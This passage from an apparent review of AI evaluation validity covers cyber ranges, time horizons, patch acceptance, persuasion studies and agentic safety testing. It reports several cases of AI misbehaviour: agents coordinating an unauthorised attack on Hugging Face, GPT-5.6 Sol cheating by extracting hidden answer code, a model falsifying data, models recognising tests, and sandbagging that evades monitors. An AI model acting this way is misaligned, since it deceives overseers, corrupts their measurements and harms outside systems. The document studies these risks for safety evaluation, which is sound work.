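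The live network also revealed differences between ARTEMIS and the professionals that are hard to anticipate on a simulated one. Eight of the ten professionals found a serious flaw through a graphical interface that ARTEMIS could not use well. But both versions of ARTEMIS exploited an old server that none of the professionals did, because it was too outdated for their browsers to open. Working without a browser can therefore help or hurt, depending on what is on the network.

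Even this study had no realistic defence, because the IT staff knew about the test and approved actions they would normally have blocked. The professionals had ten hours instead of the usual one or two weeks, and everyone had to avoid disrupting the network. The task was to find and report flaws, so the scores don't measure how often anyone could have carried out a complete attack without being caught. The study covered ten people, one network and models from 2025, so it is better evidence about the weaknesses of puzzles than about how today's agents compare with professionals.

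### Real software and monitored systems

Irregular tests models on current products without planting any flaws. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 such challenges (38 per cent), while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (15 per cent). On isolated tasks that simulate attacks on networks, the models averaged 100 and 94 per cent respectively. Someone who saw only the simulated results would have missed most of the progress and overestimated how often either model could break real products.

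Irregular sorted the real challenges by predicted difficulty. GPT-6 Astra solved 63 per cent of the easy ones, 30 per cent of the medium ones and 39 per cent of the hard ones, so experts' predictions of difficulty weren't a very good guide to how often the model succeeded. Neither model solved any of the challenges in the top category, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully protected target.

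A test that uses real software can still have an unrealistic target. In one successful attempt, GPT-6 Astra used a flaw in a common browser to run its own code, but Irregular had switched off a protective layer that browsers normally have. An attacker would have needed a second flaw to get past that layer. GPT-6 Astra also scored about the same as GPT-5.6 Sol at evading detection in Irregular's isolated tasks (52 and 51 per cent). If those tasks measure what matters on a defended network, the improvement there may be smaller than the other scores suggest.

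In *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI*, AISI tested models on a separate copy of its own cloud computing platform. The copy held no real data but had the same defences as the platform that staff use. The models began with the access of an ordinary researcher. Several found serious flaws that nobody at AISI had known about, and one combined five steps to reach other users' data for under £150.

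In the exercise, a basic commercial alert system flagged none of the agents' activity as a security event, while a more advanced one on the same platform identified some of the aggressive behaviour as abnormal. Even the advanced system only raises alerts, and someone has to act on them before an attacker finishes. Because the two products gave such different results, an evaluator measuring how much defences reduce an attacker's chances has to specify which defences.

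Government departments have also used models to look for flaws in code that they had already published. The Government Cyber Coordination Centre's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports 407 findings across nine organisations in a month, for £13,000 in model costs. The departments fixed all the critical ones. People checked the results and dismissed false alarms, and the centre attributes the best findings largely to human expertise in dividing up the problem. The exercise therefore tested models and specialists working together on real code, and the total doesn't show what a model could do alone or how many of the findings an attacker could have used.

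### When models under test reached real systems

In 2026 Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI each disclosed that models under test had reached real outside systems. These events weren't planned experiments, so no one had prepared the targets or asked their security staff not to intervene. Something milder had already happened in Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues' experiments, where attacking agents that couldn't get past the defenders attacked the computers that ran the range instead. The researchers had to add explicit limits to the agents' instructions.

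OpenAI's agents went furthest in the attack on Hugging Face in July. Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research, another research organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's premises to investigate it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

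The attack shows that AI agents can break into a real company's systems and keep an operation going for days. OpenAI's agents succeeded without planted flaws and against a network that had defenders, so the lack of defenders and the presence of planted flaws on ranges can no longer fully explain why models succeed there. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* cites a similar case, a recent intrusion by a swarm of agents, as evidence that models can now link individual tasks into a full operation.

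But the attack doesn't show how often agents succeed, because failed attempts are much less likely to become public. One publicly known intrusion could be the only success in two attempts, a rate of 50 per cent, or in 200 attempts, a rate of 0.5 per cent. The figure of 700 out of 1,200 agents isn't a success rate either, because it counts how many agents took part in a single successful attack.

Successes may also be undercounted, because a company can disclose only the intrusions that it or the victim has noticed, and the most skilful ones may be the hardest to notice. Missing failures make models look more reliable than they are, and missing successes have the opposite effect. Nobody can tell from the disclosures alone which error is larger.

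The targets were also not a representative sample. Agents that are free to look around will tend to go where they find a weakness, so one success is little evidence of how they would do against an organisation that a human attacker has chosen in advance. Few attackers could run as many agents at once as OpenAI did, and most would have to use a public version of a model, with its safeguards in place. A criminal group might therefore do much worse with the same model, though it might do better if its members could supply stolen passwords or inside knowledge.

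Developers could learn more from these events than they have made public, because they can keep records of every test run. They could count the runs in which a model had an opportunity to reach an outside system and the runs in which it tried, and record where the others stopped. They could also compare models. If models that complete "The Last Ones" got further outside than models that don't, this would be evidence that the range measures something that matters on real networks. Reports of successful attacks by strong models don't allow that comparison, because they don't show what weaker models would have done with the same opportunity.

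## Software work and persuasion: test results against real outcomes

In software work and persuasion, researchers can safely measure real outcomes and compare them with test results. They can ask a model to repair open-source software or persuade someone to give to charity, but they can't lawfully test its hacking on a stranger's network. Both fields are also relevant to serious risks. Evaluators use programming tasks to judge whether a model could work for long periods without supervision or automate the research that produces better models. A persuasive model could run scams or political campaigns with far fewer people than these take today.

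### The time horizon

METR sums up a model's skill at software tasks in one number, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long a skilled person would need for a task that the model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that the time horizon is not how long the model can keep running. A model might need only minutes for a task that takes a person all day.

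According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the tasks take people anywhere from a few minutes to a whole day. METR records how often the model succeeds at each and fits an S-shaped curve, much like the one in item response theory, with human time in place of difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−s × log₂(H ÷ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, H is the model's horizon, and s determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. For example, a hypothetical model with a horizon of four hours and an s of 0.6 would complete 92 per cent of 15-minute tasks, 77 per cent of one-hour tasks and 23 per cent of 16-hour tasks. Its success rate would reach 80 per cent only on tasks of about 48 minutes or less, so a user could not rely on it to finish a four-hour task.

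METR has used the horizon to argue that models are not yet dangerous. It estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR concluded that the model was a low-risk step beyond GPT-5 for two threats, automated AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model spreads copies of itself outside anyone's control. That conclusion also relied on the absence of risky changes to the model's design and training. A model that fails most day-long programming tasks is unlikely to manage a research project that lasts months. A long horizon is weaker evidence that a model could manage one, because research also requires deciding which experiments are worth running.

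### One model, three horizons

METR (2026) tried to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and got three very different results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

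| How METR treated the cheating attempts | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not stated |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, even though both use the same attempts by the same model. If the horizon is meant to measure ability at software tasks, this difference comes from something other than that ability (construct-irrelevant variance).

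None of the three methods is clearly right. Counting a cheating attempt as a failure underestimates the model if it could have solved the task honestly, while counting it as a success overestimates the model if it cheated because it was stuck. Excluding these attempts avoids that choice, but it left METR with no data on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. Any cheating that METR failed to detect would make even the lowest estimate too high.

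Cheating is still important evidence about whether a model could get round restrictions, because it shows that the model can find and exploit flaws in a test environment. METR thinks prompts and the exact wording of instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so two evaluators could get different horizons for the same model by phrasing the rules differently.

METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond other leading models and could not fully automate AI research. It based this mostly on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared, rather than on its own test. OpenAI also had to approve METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

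METR also has too few long tasks to measure newer models well. The Decoder reports that Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours, and that only five of METR's 228 tasks are that long, so success or failure on one or two of them can change the estimate a lot. Without a reliable measurement, the horizon can't be used to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous.

### Experienced developers with and without AI

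Even with no cheating, a horizon measures only how well a model does on self-contained tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, measured how AI affected developers' work on real software. The 16 developers in this METR trial had worked on their projects for an average of five years. They chose 246 tasks, and the researchers randomly decided whether to allow AI on each one. When AI was allowed, the developers mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

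Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (95 per cent confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24 per cent, and after the trial they still believed it had saved them 20 per cent.

At the time, leading models could solve about half the problems on SWE-bench Verified, a well-known test made from real faults in open-source software. Solving these problems doesn't guarantee that a model will save these developers much time, because someone who knows a project well may fix a fault quickly, and reading and correcting a model's attempt also takes time. Becker and colleagues examined 21 factors that could have contributed to the slowdown, including the projects' size and quality standards and the developers' experience with AI tools. Experts in mature projects may gain less from AI than most programmers, so the result is weak evidence about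 beginners or new projects.

METR began a larger trial in August 2025 with the latest tools. It brought back ten of the original developers and recruited 47 others, who together supplied more than 800 tasks. According to METR (2026), the returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Both intervals include zero, but the estimate for the returning developers had changed from a clear slowdown to a probable speedup within a year.

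The true speedup is probably larger. Some developers refused to take part because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but would take him 20.

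A trial can miss a large saving if developers leave out the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a developer has 80 tasks that take 10 hours each with or without AI, and 20 that take 20 hours each without it and 2 with it. AI would cut the total from 1,200 hours to 840, a saving of 30 per cent. If the developer submits only the first 80 tasks, the measured saving will be zero.

METR calls its data "very weak evidence" for how much the benefit has grown, and some developers could not record their hours reliably because they worked on other things while an agent ran. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis posted on a forum, calculates a speedup of 20 per cent after adjusting for some of the missing tasks and developers. Its author deliberately chose values that lean high, so the figure shows how large the bias could be and is not a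 best guess. Asking developers would not settle the matter either, since those in the first trial were wrong even about whether AI had helped.

### Patches that pass the tests

Part of the gap between test scores and real usefulness comes from the automated grading of code. Epoch AI explains that in SWE-bench Verified, a model receives a project's code and a description of a fault, and writes a patch (a proposed change to the code). The grader then runs one set of tests to check that the patch fixes the fault and another to check that everything that worked before still works.

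In real projects, maintainers (volunteers or employees) decide which patches to accept. METR (2026) paid four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 patches by five AI models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written patches that the projects had already accepted. They did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch. They approved only 68 per cent of the human-written patches, so METR divided the models' acceptance rates by 68 per cent. For example, a model with 34 per cent of its patches accepted would get an adjusted score of 50 per cent.

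After this adjustment, the models' acceptance rates were still about 24 percentage points below their scores from the automatic grader. Roughly half the patches that passed the tests would not have gone into the project. Without the adjustment the gap was about 35 points, so reviewers' inconsistency accounted for some of the apparent failure. The 68 per cent is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's confidence intervals do not account for that uncertainty.

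Maintainers rejected some patches because the code was verbose or did not follow the project's conventions, and others because they broke something else or did not fix the fault. The functional failures matter more for judging dangerous capabilities, because they would also hold back a model running its own experiments, which would have little need to meet a maintainer's style preferences. The acceptance rate therefore probably underestimates what a model could do for someone who cares only about the result.

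The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt, whereas a human developer would normally revise a patch after comments from the maintainer. METR says that it isn't claiming a basic limit on what the models can do, and that better prompting could probably fix many of the problems. OpenAI notes that the automatic tests attached to a real patch may also be too strict and reject valid solutions, because their writers wanted to check one particular change. METR found this in only one of the 27 faults it checked.

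As models improved, their failures changed. Claude Opus 4's patches were accepted barely more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but more of its rejected patches passed the tests and failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Opus 4 mainly in code quality. METR also found that automatic scores rose faster than acceptance rates, by 9.6 percentage points a year. When the comparison includes only models that were the best of their time, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points, well within the margin of error. A gap measured on 2025 models may not hold for those of late 2026.

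### Games and simulated audiences

Persuasion has no equivalent of a test suite, so researchers often use another model as the audience. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) lists several approaches, including models trained to score arguments, models that act as listeners and report their own opinions, and games. The main advantage is scale: for *Persuasiveness and Bias in LLM* (2025), researchers wrote 18 fictional personas and ran 135,000 prompts per model, far more than they could have put to people. To check the method, they looked at whether personas were easier to persuade when the persuader resembled them, and found that they were. That matches common beliefs about people, but it doesn't show that any real person would have changed their mind.

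A game can make a model look much worse at persuasion than it is. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes a game in which a persuader reveals selected facts to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. The first target was a program that responded only to relevant information. When OpenAI's o3 model had to find out what the program knew and wanted, it did no better than chance, while people did moderately well. When the targets were people, who also respond to rhetoric, o3 did better than human persuaders, although the difference was statistically significant only when the persuaders could see what the target knew and valued.

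Simulated listeners react to ordinary arguments, but not reliably as people do. Chen, Chen and Li (2026), in *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, used a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and publicly mark any reply that changes it. They took 3,016 pairs of replies, one that had changed the poster's mind and one that hadn't, and asked eight models to play the poster and judge each reply. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

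κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Half the replies had succeeded, so chance agreement is 50 per cent. The best model, GPT-5.5, had a kappa of 0.178, which means it was right about 59 per cent of the time. It is hard to predict whether one stranger will change their mind, and a human reader might not do much better. But some models also overestimated persuasiveness while others underestimated it. The error rates imply that Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite judged about 80 per cent of the replies persuasive and GLM-4.7 about 33 per cent, when the true figure was 50. The same persuader could therefore score high or low depending on which model simulated the audience. Using several models wouldn't necessarily solve this, because they agreed with one another much more than with people.

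*LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared models' predictions with individual people's answers. The researchers recruited 391 people in the UK, who gave their views on universal basic income, penalty shootouts and weight-loss drugs before and after reading three Reddit comments on each topic. Six models then simulated each participant, using details such as age and personality. When given the person's real starting opinion, five of the six models showed no consistent bias in predicting the final one, but they still missed individual answers by an average of 0.64 to 0.82 points on a five-point scale.

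The models changed their simulated opinions more often than people did, but by smaller amounts. They also failed to predict which comments people found convincing. This may be the most serious error for a persuasion test, because the evaluator usually wants to know which persuader is better. When the models weren't given people's real starting opinions, their predictions failed altogether, and details about the person didn't fix this. Many simulations run for several rounds, so small errors in one round could give the next a false starting point.

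Better simulations may be possible. Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, asked people for their opinion after every message from an AI persuader. About half barely changed their opinion, while the rest shifted a lot early on and then moved partway back. The researchers built a simulated listener that tracks several connected beliefs and updates them step by step. A deliberately naive persuader moved an ordinary simulated listener in the intended direction but moved the new one slightly the other way. The choice of listener also changed which leading models ranked as the most persuasive. A language model rated human likeness on a 100-point scale, giving the new listener 81, real people 80 and the ordinary listener about 65. These scores still need to be checked with human judges.

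### What people say and what they do

Most studies with real audiences ask participants how much they agree with a statement before and after a conversation. Their answers are only a stand-in for what they will do. Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured both agreement and action in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, which reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults. Participants talked to an AI model about a real petition and could then sign it on a separate website with their name and email address. A control group talked to a model about something neutral.

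The persuasive conversations raised the share of people who signed the petitions by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second, and also made people more favourable to the petitions. But the versions of the AI that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. Giving people information about the issue was the best strategy for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 points.

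With so few conditions, these correlations are imprecise. A standard calculation gives 95 per cent intervals of roughly −0.5 to 0.6 for the first and −0.6 to 0.8 for the second. The strategies also differed little in their effect on signing, which makes any correlation harder to detect. The experiments therefore can't rule out a moderate link. But they show that ranking strategies by their effect on attitudes can mispredict their effect on behaviour, possibly because attitudes changed most among people who had not supported the cause, while signing rose most among those who already did.

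### Debaters, canvassers and real money

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tested AI against skilled human persuaders. Participants had typed conversations with a person or an AI without being told which. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters picked the political issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved participants' agreement by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale compared with a neutral chat, and the AI systems moved it 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95 per cent interval 3.1 to 6.1).

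The AI's advantage over the debaters depended on the setting. The AI wrote an average of 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held the AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had by then received extra coaching. Participants couldn't paste in prepared text, which may have slowed the debaters more than real campaigning would. A spoken conversation might also narrow the gap, because speech would limit how quickly the AI could deliver its words.

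To test behaviour, the researchers compared Claude Opus 4.6 with 18 professional canvassers from a firm that had raised money for Save the Children. Participants talked to a canvasser or to the AI and then chose how much of a £1 bonus to give to the charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. The abstract describes the AI as "nearly 3x more effective", and these figures give a ratio of 3.2.

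That ratio compares increases over the control group, not the total amounts raised. If the control group had given 40 pence on average (an invented figure), the canvassers' group would have given 46.6 pence and the AI's group 61.3, only 1.3 times as much. The ratio is also imprecise, because the canvassers' effect could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence difference between the AI's group and the canvassers' group is more precise, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1.

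Tests predicted real outcomes better for persuasion than for software. Coding scores overstated how useful the models were to experienced developers and how many patches maintainers would accept, but AI's lead over people in changing stated opinions also appeared when donations were measured. This is probably because the opinion studies already included real listeners, the hardest part of persuasion to simulate, while the coding tests left out the people who decide whether code is good enough. Halving every test score to allow for its lack of realism would have been about right for patches but badly wrong for donations.

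The donation and opinion studies agree only on who persuades better. The donation study used one model, one charity and a different strategy from the opinion studies, so it doesn't show that a model's score on opinions predicts how much money it would raise. About four and a half months later, the researchers offered participants another £1 and could no longer detect an effect on giving from either the AI or the canvassers. AI's effect on opinions fell from 12.9 to 1.9 points after five to ten months, and the human persuaders' effect disappeared.

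Giving part of an unexpected £1 to a well-known charity also costs little and harms nobody. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) tests something closer to the real danger. It builds on tests that Google published for its Gemini 3 Pro model and covers public policy, finance and health in the US, the UK and India. The researchers attached real stakes to participants' decisions and recorded separately how often a model used manipulative techniques and whether people's beliefs and choices changed. But no ethical experiment can let a model persuade people to give up their savings, and someone whose savings are at stake has more reason to be suspicious than someone deciding what to do with a £1 bonus.

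## Models that act differently when a situation is described or simulated

In the donation study, the AI's task was to raise money, so the results show how well it could persuade people on request (a capability), but not how often a model would tend to manipulate someone without being asked (a propensity).

A simulated or written test can be good evidence of a model's propensity to cause harm but not of its capability, or the reverse. Suppose evaluators build a fake online bank and give a model access to a customer's account. If the model believes the bank is real, whether it takes the money is good evidence of its propensity to steal. It is no evidence that the model could rob a real bank, because the fake one has no security to get past. A written exam on bank security can show that a model knows how thefts work, but not whether it would commit one.

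Tests of capability and propensity also need different instructions. To measure capability, evaluators tell the model to try as hard as it can, and a single success shows that it can do the task. The same instruction would ruin a test of propensity, which measures what the model does without being pushed. For propensity, evaluators also need to know how often the behaviour happens under real-world conditions, since even one harmful act in 10,000 runs could matter in a model that runs millions of times a day.

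### Asking a model what it would do

The simplest way to measure a model's propensities is to ask it what it would do. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) criticises tests that describe a situation in a few lines, ask the model to judge it or choose an action, and treat the answer as evidence of how safe the model is. In one of the paper's examples, the model is a babysitter who can either expose a child to something lethal or keep the child safe and entertained, and picking the second option shows only that the model can recognise the right answer.

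Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young start from the premise that safety depends on what a system does when people use it. They add that a language model is most dangerous when used as an agent, with scaffolding that lets it use tools, keep notes and act over many steps. A questionnaire records only what the model writes without that scaffolding. An evaluator who uses one to draw a conclusion about the agent therefore has to assume that the model's answers carry over to its behaviour inside a scaffold, and that this behaviour carries over from one real situation to another. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young concentrate on the first assumption, which they think other researchers have neglected.

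They doubt it because an agent differs from a bare model in its inputs, its outputs, its interaction with the world and its internal processing. In one of their examples, a model reads in a questionnaire that its company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and it is asked whether it would. An agent at that company would receive chat messages about lunch, a fire safety policy and a cheerful email about a new model, and would have to work out that it was about to be replaced. It would also have to think of copying itself without anyone suggesting it, and assemble the plan from ordinary commands, adjusting to the result of each one. Meanwhile, the scaffold would store its notes and prompt it to plan.

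The next premise is that these differences change how models behave. The best evidence cited comes from studies in which models refused harmful requests in chat but carried them out when acting as agents. Another cited experiment, by MacDiarmid and colleagues, found that standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks. Some of the other evidence cited is less relevant. For example, a model with tools answered 27.3 per cent of one set of questions correctly, while a similar model without tools answered 3.9 per cent. This shows that tools make a model more capable, but a more capable agent could still have the same propensities.

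A questionnaire might still work if models could predict their own behaviour, but Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that a model would also have to report its prediction honestly. Models often change their answers when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning, and contradictory predictions about the same situation can't both be right. Psychologists face a similar problem with personality questionnaires, and they check whether people who describe themselves as outgoing behave that way.

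Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young conclude that questionnaires lack construct validity as measures of an agent's safety unless someone does a similar check for models. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and that a good questionnaire may be valid for risks that arise within a chat.

### Refusing in words and calling the tool

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, tested the assumption about scaffolds directly. They wrote 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law, half of them harmful. Each request came in three versions: an ordinary chat message, a message to a model with tools, and a message that also pressed the model to comply. Some of the tools could place trades, retrieve patient records or change grades. A program checked each tool call against 20 rules, such as whether it requested protected data or left out a required authorisation.

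Their main measure covers only the requests that a model refused in chat:

divergence = (requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call) ÷ (requests refused in chat)

With ordinary tool prompts, divergence ranged from 10 to 52 per cent across five open models. Judging whether refusal in chat predicts fewer unsafe calls also requires the unsafe rate for requests the model didn't refuse, which can be calculated from the other published figures. Llama 3.1, for example, refused 76 per cent of harmful requests in chat and made unsafe calls on 22.9 per cent of those. Its unsafe rate across all harmful requests was 28.9 per cent, so its rate on the 24 per cent it didn't refuse must have been about 48 per cent.

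| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Unsafe calls on refused requests | Unsafe calls on other requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% | 62% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% | 48% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% | 24% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% | 14% |

A refusal in chat roughly halved the chance of an unsafe call for Llama and Gemma but made little difference for Qwen. Chat refusals therefore have some criterion validity for tool use, but an evaluator who relied on them would have badly misjudged Qwen. It refused about as often as Llama in chat, but made more than twice as many unsafe calls as Llama on the requests each had refused.

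A model may make few unsafe calls because it seldom uses tools, rather than because it is cautious. Command R used a tool on only 11 per cent of harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also used tools on only 40 per cent of benign requests, compared with 83 per cent for Llama, so its low overall use of tools may be the main reason it looked safe.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of having tools, because the wording changed too, and only the tool versions mentioned tools. Instructions also affected divergence. With a neutral description of its role, Gemma's divergence was 25 per cent, and explicit safety reminders cut it to 3 per cent. With the same reminders, Qwen's was still 39 per cent, down from 63.

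Another difficulty is deciding what counts as a refusal. A model without tools may say it can't transfer money only because it has no way to do so. *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (2026) counts an answer as a refusal only if the model declines because the request is harmful or not allowed. A study that counted both kinds of answer as refusals would exaggerate how often models stop refusing such requests when they get tools.

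None of the five models was among the strongest of 2026, but *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026) notes that Cartagena and Teixeira had already found a similar divergence in frontier models. It also describes a small pilot in which training models to refuse harmful requests in text reduced their harmful tool calls in some cases. One model also made fewer harmless calls, so part of the training's effect was to reduce its tool use overall.

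Gupta and colleagues looked for a cause inside the models and found that a pattern of internal activity associated with refusal was weaker in four of the five when tools were available. Restoring the pattern to its strength in chat prevented between 13 and 90 per cent of unsafe tool calls, depending on the model, but mostly by stopping the model from using a tool at all. This result supports Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's claim about internal processing, though the weakened pattern explains only part of the divergence.

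### When another model plays the environment

Building a convincing replacement for every tool and website takes time, so evaluators often use tool emulation, in which a second language model generates the environment's responses. If the model under test tries to list files, the second model writes a plausible list. If it emails a colleague, the second model writes the colleague's reply. Evaluators can simulate a new company or website just by describing it.

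The emulator can make mistakes that a real computer wouldn't. It may omit a file that it generated an hour earlier, accept a command that would fail on a real machine, or reject one that would work. It also generates people's reactions, so if the model under test sends malicious code to a simulated volunteer, the result depends on how careful the emulator portrays the volunteer as being. Emulation is therefore better for measuring what a model attempts than whether the attempt would succeed. Even the attempts may be unrepresentative if inconsistencies reveal that the environment is simulated, or if the emulator wrongly blocks every legitimate solution.

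OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of how realistic an emulator is. OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff and had GPT-6 Astra redo the final turn of each conversation with emulated tools. Another model, shown both versions and asked to pick the real one, chose the new version 42.6 per cent of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50 per cent of the time, but so would a poor one if the judge couldn't spot its flaws. Because only the final turn was new, the emulator also had few chances to produce contradictory outputs.

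In these simulations, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs and 73 of GPT-5.6 Sol's. Both models did the same tasks in the same emulator, so the comparison between them is more reliable than a prediction of real-world behaviour based on either figure.

For a separate sabotage test, OpenAI rebuilt services such as storage and access control as working software. Such software keeps track of its own state, so evaluators can check whether the sabotage worked. Building it takes more effort than writing a description for an emulator, and it can't simulate people realistically.

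### Recognising a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Evaluators usually measure it by having another model read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and flag any mention of a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that the share of chains of thought flagged this way rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent during one experimental OpenAI training run.

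More recent figures vary with the test. In Apollo's tests, GPT-6 Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1 per cent of samples at its second-highest level of reasoning effort and 50.6 per cent at its highest. GPT-5.5 did so in 27.7 per cent at the second-highest level. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, the rate was 9.6 per cent for Astra and 2.8 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. It was 0.76 per cent in the original conversations, though those came from a mixture of models. Apollo built its scenarios to tempt a model into deception, which may make them easier to recognise as tests than routine coding tasks.

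When a model often recognises that it is being tested, even a large difference in results can be hard to interpret. In one simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified data in 36 of 100 runs and Astra in 17 of 10,000. Astra may be far more honest than GPT-5.6 Sol, or it may have recognised the test more often. Apollo, which had only three days for its work, concluded that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

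A model may also behave worse when it suspects a test. A model trying to look safe has a reason to behave well then, but one that treats its surroundings as simulated may treat an attack as harmless, even if the surroundings are real. Anthropic reports that in the evaluations behind its own 2026 incidents, Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet.

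A model can mention that it may be being tested without this affecting what it does. OpenAI therefore separately counts cases in which reasoning about grading or monitoring seems to lead to the model's action, though it acknowledges that reading the reasoning can't establish cause. It also compared the two models on only the coding tasks where neither mentioned being tested. Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer flags for serious misbehaviour, compared with 53 per cent fewer across all tasks. The mentions evidently don't explain Astra's advantage, but the comparison would still include tasks where a model suspected a test and didn't write that down.

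Models that suspect a test without saying so in their written reasoning are becoming a bigger problem for measuring test awareness. OpenAI found that Astra tends to write shorter and less informative reasoning than GPT-5.6 Sol. Among passages of similar length, Astra also followed instructions about how to reason, such as using only lowercase letters, 60.9 per cent of the time, compared with 16.1 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If measured awareness falls in a later model, the model may be noticing fewer tests or just writing less about them.

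Removing the clues is difficult even without emulation. AISI ran an open-source agent, OpenClaw, in an isolated environment on its own research platform and tried to hide this from the agent. The agent still identified AISI by name and inferred the identity of one human operator.

### Underperforming on purpose

Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms on a test, can weaken the case for ruling out a capability, and making the test more realistic can't fix this. A model could choose to fail even a laboratory simulation that reproduced every detail of the real work.

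OpenAI reports that Astra, when told to underperform, can do so without alerting monitors designed to catch it. Under this section's distinction, this is a capability, and it doesn't show that Astra underperforms unprompted. But it means a lack of alarms from those monitors is weak evidence that a low score is genuine. OpenAI adds that evaluators often can't tell from a model's actions alone whether it failed on purpose, which makes the loss of informative reasoning more serious.

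More tests of the same kind can identify some dangerous models, but not those that imitate a weaker model perfectly. In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 models had a dangerous capability. If 20 of those 100 were perfect imitators, enough testing could identify the other 80, but the 20 would remain hidden among the 900 incapable models. Each remaining model would then have a 2.2 per cent chance of being dangerous (20 ÷ 920). Safeguards in that example were justified above 1 per cent, so even unlimited testing would not be enough to drop them. To get below 1 per cent, evaluators would need evidence that doesn't depend on the model's cooperation, such as the training check that Clymer and colleagues recommend.

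### Simulated attacks and attacks on the live internet

AISI has tested for supply-chain attacks both in simulation and, unintentionally, on the real internet. In these attacks, an attacker slips malicious code into software that other people will use.

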